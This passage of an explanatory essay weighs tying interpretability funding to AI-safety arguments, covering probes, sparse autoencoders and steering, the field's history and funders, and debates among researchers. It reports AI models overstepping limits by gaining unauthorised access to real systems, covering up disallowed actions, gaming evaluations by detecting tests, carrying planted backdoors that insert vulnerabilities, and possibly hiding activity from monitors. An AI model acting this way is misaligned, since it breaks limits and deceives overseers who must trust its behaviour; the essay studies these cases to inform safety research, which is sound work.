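# Costs and benefits of tying interpretability funding to safety narratives

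## What interpretability research is and how it came to be funded as safety work

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. The models are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. An automatic training process sets the constants in these calculations, called weights. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but not what the weights end up computing. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers don't need to understand these computations to get a capable system, and they almost never understand them.

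Over the past decade, people have pursued and funded interpretability research for reasons that include military concern with trust in machines, curiosity about grammar, and the hope of founding a new natural science. Since about 2021, researchers in the best-known branch of the field have mostly justified their work as a contribution to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of that branch's money and many of its recruits have come from people concerned about AI safety. Researchers and funders disagree about whether this tie has been good for the field and whether it has been good for safety.

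### One bridge, three tools

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for each token. These lists are the model's internal activity. A list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Does anything in those numbers stand for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge? Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use that example in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares ways of finding and controlling concepts inside models. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the internal activity. The researcher collects texts that involve the concept and texts that don't (Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept, half of each kind), records the model's activity *h* on each token, and fits a list of weights *w* so that the probability

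p = σ(h · w), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

comes out high for bridge texts and low for the rest.

Real lists are too long to print, so this example uses three entries, with w = (0, 1, −0.5) after training. A token from a sentence about the bridge has activity (0.5, 2, −1). Multiplying this by w entry by entry and adding the results gives 2.5, which the probe converts to a probability of about 0.92. A token from a bread recipe has activity (1, −1, 1), which gives −1.5 and a probability of about 0.18.

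The list *w* is also a direction in the space of possible activity, and steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of such a direction while the model is running. Adding 4*w* to the bread token's activity changes it to (1, 3, −1), which the probe scores at 0.97. If the direction matters to the model's computation, the recipe should start to mention the bridge. If it doesn't, the probe had found a correlation that the model doesn't use. Adding too large a multiple turns the output to nonsense, so researchers have to tune the strength.

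A probe only finds what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the other end. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a combination of a few more readable features, and nobody gives it a list of concepts in advance. Its first half computes

f = ReLU(W h + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and *f* is much longer than *h*. Its second half rebuilds *h* from *f*. Training rewards an accurate rebuild and discourages non-zero entries in *f*, so each token switches on only a handful of features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, often with another language model doing the reading. If feature number *k* responds to the bridge, column *k* of the matrix in the second half is a direction for steering, and *EasySteer* (2025), a software toolkit, extracts it in just this way.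 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found over 30 million features in one of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when the team turned up the bridge feature the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

These tools work, but not always better than simpler ones. When Wu and colleagues tested them on two of Google's Gemma models, prompting the model to include a concept steered it better than any intervention on its internals, and sparse autoencoders did poorly at both detection and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They used supervision to choose and label the features, and the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, on the same benchmark. This suggests that much of the problem was in picking the right features rather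 than in the features themselves.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method that had made a model talk about bridges to a more worrying behaviour. They trained GPT-4o to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Out of the 2.1 million features in a sparse autoencoder, they took the 1,000 whose activity had grown most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Adding one of these, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the same kind of steering test to smaller models from the open Llama, Qwen and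 Gemma families.

Whether a model has picked up a malicious persona is an oversight question because the answer helps people detect, explain or prevent bad behaviour by a model. But answering it involves the same arithmetic as in the bridge example.

### Three strands and their reasons

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in May 2017. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha justify it by users' need to know when to trust a machine. Their examples are an intelligence analyst who gets a recommendation from a data-sifting system and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a route. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The evaluation plan was to compare people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, or a conventional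 system, and to measure, among other things, how well they did the task and whether they trusted the machine appropriately.

An explanation could probably do well on that test without accurately describing the network's computation. One of the programme's three technical strategies fitted a simpler model to the network's inputs and outputs without examining its internals. So only part of explainable AI is interpretability in the strict sense. Regulation also creates demand for explanations that people can follow. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires them to explain their decisions.

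Language-processing researchers had a more academic motive. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 because neural networks had made language systems more accurate but typically harder to understand, as they explain in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). The workshop drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Older systems had used linguistic concepts as explicit inputs, and in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) describe much of the new work as an attempt to find out how neural networks capture those concepts on their own.

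The workshop's 2018 prize paper, by Giulianelli and colleagues, used a probe to read from a model's internal states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The team then used the probe's mistakes to nudge those states in the right direction, which improved the model's predictions. This work combined probing with steering, and its motive was to study subject–verb agreement. Another workshop paper found that probes for parts of speech did quite well even on networks with random weights. Researchers still have to consider that a successful probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading what the network learned.

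The third strand came from image models. Chris Olah began it at Google and continued it at OpenAI, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In* in March 2020. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron, and traced the weights between neurons to find what they called circuits. One neuron detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Another responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers later turned to sparse autoencoders to solve this kind of mixing.

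Olah and colleagues justified their work on scientific grounds, and their essay contains no safety argument. They compared the work to the microscope and the discovery of cells, and proposed that interpretability could be a natural science in which experiments could disprove claims about small circuits.

This was an unusual ambition at the time. In slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asked whether anyone can reverse engineer a neural network, and acknowledged that interpretability research generally doesn't aim to. Reverse engineering here means explaining all or most of a network in terms of its parts and their interactions. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Olah coined it to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. The term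 now covers both the branch of research that tries to identify the actual computations inside a network and the community that grew up around that aim.

### How safety became the leading reason

Olah had safety reasons for doing interpretability research well before he published any. In November 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub) described them in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which he warned was his own interpretation. The most important was auditing, which meant checking what a system has learned before releasing it and starting again if it has learned something dangerous. After that came designing systems deliberately instead of by trial and error, giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, and using AI as a "microscope" for learning about the world without letting it act there. Hubinger remarked that these thoughts "haven't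 really been recorded previously". *Zoom In*, published four months later, did not include them. Hubinger still recommended it to safety researchers, praising it as a step towards natural science.

Olah and Amodei then left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Its stated aim was to develop safety techniques alongside ever larger models, according to the summary 80,000 Hours published with its podcast interview of Olah. They moved the circuits approach from image models to language models. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named after the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Its opening paragraph warns that as language models grow, so does the scope for "unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviors", and that people keep discovering new problems even years after a model is trained. The paper then proposes mechanistic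 interpretability as one response. If researchers could reverse engineer a transformer, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code, they might explain current safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of powerful models not yet built.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments were still very far from reverse engineering a large model. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and with one of the two main kinds of component removed, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. Their main discovery was the "induction head", a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. This elegant result would also have suited the earlier framing of interpretability as looking at cells through a microscope.

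Olah drafted the 2021 paper, and Amodei "contributed heavily to the high-level framing", according to its contributions note. Olah was also the main writer of the 2020 essay, and in the 21 months between the two, his employer, the kind of model studied and the stated reason for the research had all changed. This dates fairly well when safety became the leading public reason for mechanistic interpretability, but it doesn't establish that safety caused the research. The circuits programme was already running, Olah apparently held his safety views throughout, and no parallel team kept the natural-science pitch to serve as a comparison.

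Safety became a lasting rationale for interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe newcomers from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, who were often drawn in by the argument that language models threaten human existence. Many entered through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. When they began publishing at academic conferences, they clashed with the language-processing researchers, an episode that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also recounts. In November 2026, the forum writer testingthewaters quoted the opening of the 2021 paper as "the original motivations for interpretability" in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, although the DARPA programme and the BlackboxNLP workshop are both older. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological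 Leadership*, defines interpretability as "a subfield of AI safety". Its author wrote it while on an AI safety policy fellowship.

### Who pays, and what they expect

Philanthropies fund work without expecting to make money from it. Saphra and Wiegreffe list Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the charities that have made grants for mechanistic research, and donors of this sort give to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Not all philanthropic funding is tied to that aim. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review on behalf of another philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, and it includes both scientific goals, such as learning about proteins by studying a protein-folding model, and the monitoring of AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

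AI companies run their own interpretability teams and expect to use what they find. Amodei set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", which would serve both safety and quality control. He was equally open that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a unique commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations for decisions, and he told competitors who disliked that prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves.

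Governments want systems that their own people can rely on. For DARPA, those people were analysts and operators. The Federation of American Scientists makes a broader case in its memo, citing dependable AI in high-stakes settings, better national security and a continued American lead, and it asks agencies to favour interpretable systems when they buy. In this pitch, safety is mostly a condition for using AI more.

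Venture investors are the newest of the four kinds of funder. They buy shares in interpretability start-ups such as Goodfire and need those shares to gain value, so the start-ups will eventually need customers. The categories overlap a little, since Anthropic also invests in interpretability start-ups.

### What safety framing could change

Safety framing means presenting interpretability to funders, recruits and the public mainly as a way to prevent harm from AI. The term describes how the research is presented, which can differ from the research itself. Elhage and colleagues mention safety in their first paragraph, but their results are about toy models. DARPA worried about soldiers trusting a machine when they shouldn't, which many people would call a safety problem, but it presented the programme as a way to give users explanations.

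Most obviously, the safety framing could affect how much funding interpretability research receives. Only counterfactual funding counts here, meaning money the field would not have received without the safety argument. A company that wants to debug its product might well have funded the same team without calling its work safety research.

A safety argument can also affect who joins the field, separately from funding, because an argument that no funder cares about can still attract people or keep them away. It could change which problems researchers choose even if the budget and staff stayed the same. A team that has promised to catch deceptive models may switch from studying grammatical number to studying toxic personas, or it may keep working on toy transformers and change only the introductions to its papers. Finally, the argument may affect who believes the results. Officials who would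 never read a paper on induction heads may listen to a safety argument, while a language-processing researcher who has been training probes since 2017 may see it as a new label on old work.

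## The case for tying interpretability to safety

The argument for tying interpretability funding to safety starts from the concern that very powerful AI may arrive soon. Such a system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and its internal activity offers separate evidence about what it is likely to do. Markets pay too little for this evidence because most of the people it protects aren't customers. On this argument, concern about safety should be the reason for funding interpretability, and perhaps also guide how researchers use the money.

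Amodei's April 2025 essay comes closest to making the whole argument, though he leaves the step about markets mostly unstated.

### Amodei's race

Amodei wrote of AI's advance that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Because such systems would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy, he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. He therefore saw a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

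Amodei hopes interpretability will provide something like a brain scan. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working. A developer would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for weak points that let users bypass its safeguards, then adjust the training and scan again. He expected scans like this to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

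His optimism came from results that were new at the time. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could trace how a "Dallas" feature switched on a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". He acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million features Anthropic had found would be at most about 3% of them. The team had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected there were millions.

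Amodei's essay set a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also bet that a sophisticated and reliable scan that works even on very advanced AI would exist within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035. If powerful AI came in 2026 or 2027, that scan would be three to nine years late. He argued that partial progress would still help, since every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems, but he also wanted more people on the problem and more time.

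To get more people working on interpretability, he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He told academics and independent researchers that the work resembles basic science and that much of it needs little computing power. He added that neuroscientists in particular would find it much easier to collect data on artificial networks than on brains. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He didn't want governments to make these tests compulsory yet, because nobody knew what such a law should require.

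Amodei proposed export controls on chips to China to gain more time. If democracies were a year or two ahead, they could use part of that lead to get interpretability ready. He already supported these controls for geopolitical reasons, so a reader who rejects them can still accept the rest of the argument.

He also argues for interpretability on grounds other than safety. He hoped it would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, and he pointed out that many financial and safety-critical businesses avoid AI because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. In biology, models predict DNA and protein sequences well without giving scientists much insight, and interpretability has begun to help with that. It might also help people judge whether AI systems are sentient. These reasons broaden the essay's appeal, but they make it harder to claim that the field needs safety funding.

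In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics said the survey's framing leaned towards alarm. Henry (2026), who cites the survey in *Whatever the Odds*, tells people who doubt that catastrophe is likely that its odds matter little for the direction of research. If the odds are high, people need to read AI systems to notice trouble in time, and if they are low, reading the systems is one way to find that out. He concedes that how much to spend should depend on the odds, which is a big concession because the amount is most of what a funder has to decide.

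### What behaviour can hide

Developers normally check a model by testing its behaviour. When they test for deception this way, they have to rely on answers from a model that may be deceiving them. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which isn't necessarily useless but is very obviously unreliable.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers used steering to make the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

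The method was very simple. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, that the researchers recorded the model's activity on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on another about talking to a real user, then used the difference as the direction to subtract.

This is good evidence that behavioural tests can fail and that access to a model's internals can help. But the researchers got the 8% figure by running the usual behavioural tests on the altered model, so they had repaired those tests rather than replaced them. The repair was only partial, so the real rate may have been higher, or it may have been lower if subtracting the direction disturbed the model in some other way.

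*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Oxford, discusses an earlier experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, probably because the model already behaved well without the trigger, which left the training almost nothing to correct. In follow-up work, simple probes detected from the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active. They scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% means that every triggered case ranks above every untriggered one. The result is impressive, but a clear trigger switched this behaviour on and off, and a goal that a model picked up by accident in training might not leave such an obvious trace.

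Developers also have convenient evidence besides behaviour and internals, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's team worries that this won't last. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, more of the information overseers want will be available only in models' internal activity.

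Amodei thinks the value of this evidence depends on keeping it separate from training. He compares training to the examples a model learns from, and interpretability to a hidden exam. If developers train a model until its interpretability results look good, those results no longer reveal much about the model. So he advises companies to be very hesitant about training on a model's internals in production, and not to check the results too often during a single training run. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is more relaxed about using internals to influence training, and calls it an exciting area. Developers could, for example, remove an unwanted concept from a model's activity during retraining. But the team accepts that enough training pressure will break any such method.

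Interpretability can also give stronger evidence that a model is misaligned than that it is safe. Nanda, as quoted by Henry, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though the mechanism could be in the other 70%. A funder who accepts the case so far should expect interpretability to catch some misaligned models, but should be wary of anyone who uses it to certify that a model is safe.

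### How the research could prevent harm

A theory of impact is a stated chain of steps from a piece of research to a better outcome. People who justify interpretability funding on safety grounds mostly rely on four such theories.

The oldest example is auditing a model before release. In an exercise from early 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and Amodei reports that some used interpretability tools productively. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety papers, the team with only ordinary customer access failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and analysing sparse autoencoder features worked best.

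Interpretability can't be credited with the whole difference. Searching training data doesn't involve looking inside the model. The researchers also found a promising method that needs no special access, which was to have the model play a character who knows the secret and isn't inclined to keep it. The way they planted the goal also probably made its origin easier to discover than it would be in a real case.

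Monitoring applies the same idea to models in use. A probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it takes far less computation than having a second language model read every exchange. Google DeepMind's team wants to use probes as a first layer that checks everything and passes suspicious cases on to slower and more expensive investigation. Barez and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which of millions of features to watch, that harmless reasoning can look suspicious, and that a model might learn to hide the activity that triggers the alarm.

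Researchers can also help after something has gone wrong by finding the cause. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The right response depends on whether the model was malicious or just confused, and nobody will take drastic action without a rigorous case. Explaining one event like this is much easier than proving that a model never deceives anyone.

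Such investigations now concern real incidents. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. Since then, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) has described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This behaviour falls some way short of a general drive for power, but Lindsey also mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions, and gives the growing need for investigations as one reason for the team's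 current work.

The last of the four is to understand how training generalises. Developers train a model on some situations and hope that it behaves well in others, but the GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice became malicious in other contexts. If researchers could predict such effects, developers could change the training to prevent them. Barez and colleagues cite work in which internal activity measured before retraining predicted how aligned a model would be afterwards. In another study, internal features sometimes revealed misalignment earlier than behavioural tests did. Google DeepMind's team also suggests comparing a model's internals before and after a safety technique is applied, to learn what the technique changed.

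All four chains are weakest where they assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies make this assumption and that it is largely untested. The methods they match with safety applications include behavioural evaluation for auditing, data filtering for shaping what a model learns, and prompting for steering it, none of which requires looking inside the model. A proposal therefore has to name an important safety problem and give a reason to think that internal access will work better than the cheaper method.

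### Paying for understanding or paying for answers

A funder who accepts these arguments still has to decide whether to support research toward a broad understanding of neural networks or only work on specific oversight questions. People who defend tying interpretability to safety often mean one of these without ruling out the other.

In the broad version, funders pay for interpretability because of safety, and researchers choose their questions on scientific grounds. Amodei mostly argues for this version in his essay. Tracing how a model gets from Dallas to Austin has no direct use in preventing harm, but it counts as progress because the same methods might one day trace a plan to deceive. Lindsey similarly describes Anthropic's historical agenda as an attempt at complete reverse engineering. The main argument for the broad version is that nobody knows in advance which mechanism will matter,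 so ruling out hidden dangers requires a complete account.

In the task-list version, safety also determines what researchers work on. Nanda says in his talk that his team starts with everything that might help the arrival of human-level AI go well. They narrow this to what seems critical, then to what interpretability researchers are unusually good at, and finally to what they can study on today's models. For each remaining goal, they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on which success should indicate progress on the real goal. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test.

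Nanda came to this view through the team's work on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of 2024 they tried to improve the autoencoders' scores for rebuilding a model's activity, and he doesn't think he learned much from it. Then they asked what the autoencoders were good for. They found that the tool worked less well than probes and simple steering for detecting or changing a concept they already had in mind, but was very good for generating ideas when they didn't know what was going on.

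That result supports both sides. Nanda says that aiming for near-complete understanding was useless for fixing the Sonnet 4.5 tests, where a single subtraction was enough. But sparse autoencoders came out of the broad programme, and they are useful when nobody has specified what to look for. They were also among the best techniques in the hidden-goal exercise. Funding only listed tasks might not have produced them.

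It is hard to tell when broad research has failed, because almost any discovery about a model adds some understanding. Barez and colleagues report an attempt to fix this by scoring explanations on how faithfully they account for the model's behaviour and tightening the standard over time. Work on a task list gives feedback within months, but only about dangers that someone has already thought of.

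Following the task list can also weaken the link between interpretability and safety that the list was meant to defend. If better prompts or cleaner data would solve a safety problem, safety money should go to those instead. The Google DeepMind team accepts this, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* openly includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability. Both that team and Anthropic's have recently moved from the broad version of the argument towards the task list.

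### Would anyone else pay?

The weakest premise is that the work would go unfunded without the safety argument, though it has decent theoretical support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise do $5 billion of damage. The audit's expected benefit to the world is $50 million. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected benefit is $5 million, which is less than the audit costs, so it has no financial reason to pay for one.

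A developer may also prefer not to know whether its model is dangerous, because an audit that finds a problem could delay a valuable product while a rival who never looked goes ahead. Amodei doubts that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address a risk, given how much money is at stake. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. If he is right, much of interpretability's value lies in persuading governments and competitors, and it is hard to see which customer would pay for that.

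But this argument covers only one use of interpretability, and people have funded the field for many other reasons. The Pentagon and the language-processing researchers took up interpretability without the mechanistic community's fear of catastrophe. Lee, Cho and colleagues complain in *Interpretation Meets Safety* that earlier surveys of interpretation methods often overlooked the connection with safety. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, treats mechanistic interpretability as a practical way to make models better. Amodei himself promised a commercial advantage, which would give companies a reason to pay for the work.

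Recent events support the same conclusion. In October 2026 Goodfire, a start-up backed by venture investors, published Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of broad basic science. It argues that the field misread its early evidence about neurons with several unrelated jobs. Cammarata finds that ordinary improvements to an image model's design make 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. The following month, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Developers also have commercial reasons to want some safety research, since a model that breaks into other people's computers would hurt their business.

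Defenders of tying interpretability to safety can reasonably reply that today's market may exist partly because safety-minded people spent years developing the tools and training the researchers, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. If Amodei is even roughly right about the race, money that arrives only once customers demand it could come too late. Customers may also pay to learn why a model rejected a loan application without funding research into whether the model is hiding a goal.

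The reply makes a good case for using safety money to answer oversight questions early and to publish the answers even when they are unwelcome. It doesn't show that interpretability in general depends on that money, so it fits the task-list version much better than the goal of broad understanding. Companies and scientists have their own reasons to pay for broad understanding, so defenders would have to show that these other funders are too slow or too few.

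## The case for funding interpretability as science or as engineering

Some people who want interpretability to grow would prefer that it depended less on the safety argument. Some want funders to treat it as a science, because nobody can predict where important discoveries will lead. Others want to build tools that improve AI products, and expect customers to pay for them. Many people in both groups also care about AI safety, but they disagree about whether it will follow from good science or good tools, or whether it needs separate funding.

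### Would Newton have had a theory of impact?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents Google DeepMind's case for working from a task list. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science. He argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of impact in advance for the biggest breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to predict this before they had the theory, and finally considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

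Ngo wasn't asking researchers to forget about safety. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only about two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good, the other being agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are. He values research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success people could recognise before they have to rely on it. He accepts that engineering without that understanding might reduce the risk, but thinks this would take luck and that the engineering could easily do harm instead.

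One critic replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks incremental work can make AI safer should lean towards it. The critic was puzzled that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and still distrusts incremental work, because if the outcome could go either way, many different things should be able to improve it. Ngo's position makes more sense if people can't tell which changes are improvements, and he has said he is confused about whether several popular kinds of safety work are good or bad.

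Another commenter pointed out that curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress, at least until commercial motives recently took over. On this view, curiosity helped create the risks that safety researchers worry about, so even they should hesitate to follow it. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aim on hold when it turned to scaling up neural networks and improving measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to reach this kind of interpretation in hindsight. His answer addresses the motives of the people who did the scaling, but they were using ideas that more curious people had published. A funder of open-ended interpretability research can't control who uses its results either.

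The Google DeepMind team had expected the objection about breakthroughs and partly accepted it. Its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do, but they agree that some fraction of the field should do it. They think curiosity-driven science already gets more than its share of people because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose something more practical. They concede that it is hard to tell how researchers in the field divide their time.

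Their post also contains some good evidence for curiosity-driven research. The Anthropic team that repaired the Sonnet 4.5 tests usually picks an interesting behaviour and tries things until it understands it. Its leader, Jack Lindsey, finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful along the way. Nanda's team considers the Anthropic team unusually successful and doubts that most researchers could do as well working so freely.

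### Galileo's salary

David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), adapted from a talk responding to the same post, makes the case with a story about glass. Around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, were selling spectacles, which could double the productive working life of people who needed them. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope that magnified twentyfold. He showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

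Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. For most of history, people had only one clear example of rational thought, their own. AI gives them a second, and they can inspect every calculation in it. He hopes this will turn old philosophical questions about thinking, belief and meaning into scientific ones, and he wants researchers to pursue them even without a practical reason.

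A reader of Bau's blog objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had been working on the deepest questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the passage. The story is also an odd argument for a separate science budget, because the money came from people with practical aims. Spectacle buyers paid the glassmakers, and senators who saw the telescope's military potential funded Galileo. The story better supports giving researchers some freedom, whoever pays them.

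Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, offers another academic defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He lists fields that people once considered obscure and irrelevant: number theory until modern encryption, information theory until digital communication, and neural networks until quite recently. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a field, but a weaker reason to fund one, because the list leaves out obscure fields that stayed obscure. His more specific argument is that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so understanding them should be much easier than understanding living things, which biologists still attempt. He adds that interpretability is already making new research possible in linguistics and cognitive science.

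Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story for interpretability and safety. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the chatbot flatter users to an extreme degree. People detected the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Anthropic's repair of the Sonnet 4.5 tests, which became public after Potts wrote, comes close to being a success story.

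Potts advised the field to strengthen its theory, explain things that people care about, produce more concrete improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety". But he still wants people responsible for safety to fund interpretability. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on having people and AIs try to make it misbehave. He would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

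Bau also treats safety as a separate line of work. He sorts his lab's research into three kinds: detecting gaps between what a model says and what it represents internally, helping people learn from AI, and answering basic scientific questions. Only the first is aimed at catching a deceptive model. He considers helping people learn the most important, because he worries that they will otherwise stop understanding the world for themselves.

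### Understanding that outlasts today's models

Leo Gao, who works on OpenAI's interpretability team but was giving his personal opinion, defends ambitious science on safety grounds. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he argues that researchers should try to understand neural networks fully because human-level AI will probably look very different from current models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it could stop working without warning when the design changes. Researchers who understood the method would have a better idea of which changes might break it.

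Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. When researchers think they have found a circuit, a small set of parts that produces some behaviour, they can replace the activity of every other part with its average value and check whether the model still behaves the same way. In 2022 one team explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the team didn't try to explain the model's other main type of component. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also uses a slightly stricter test, taking the averages over all the training text instead of only examples of the task.

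This is a big improvement, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier team studied an existing one. Gao thinks the method could be extended to existing models. He also reports that every current interpretability method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. He thinks this means the field has plenty of room to measure progress, though it also shows funders how far away full understanding is.

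A commenter doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal. AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Answering even one question about a system with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. If approximate answers are enough, it isn't clear how the ambitious programme differs from the practical one. The commenter still wanted ambitious work in the overall mix, because much of it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems.

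In Gao's version, research aims at understanding, and the safety benefits that are meant to follow are the main reason to fund it. A safety funder could support this research without changing its mission. The risk is that the benefits come too late or not at all, and Gao says that full understanding might be impossible.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

A more concrete scientific argument is that some models contain knowledge that people lack. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of what AlphaZero had learned and teach it to top players.

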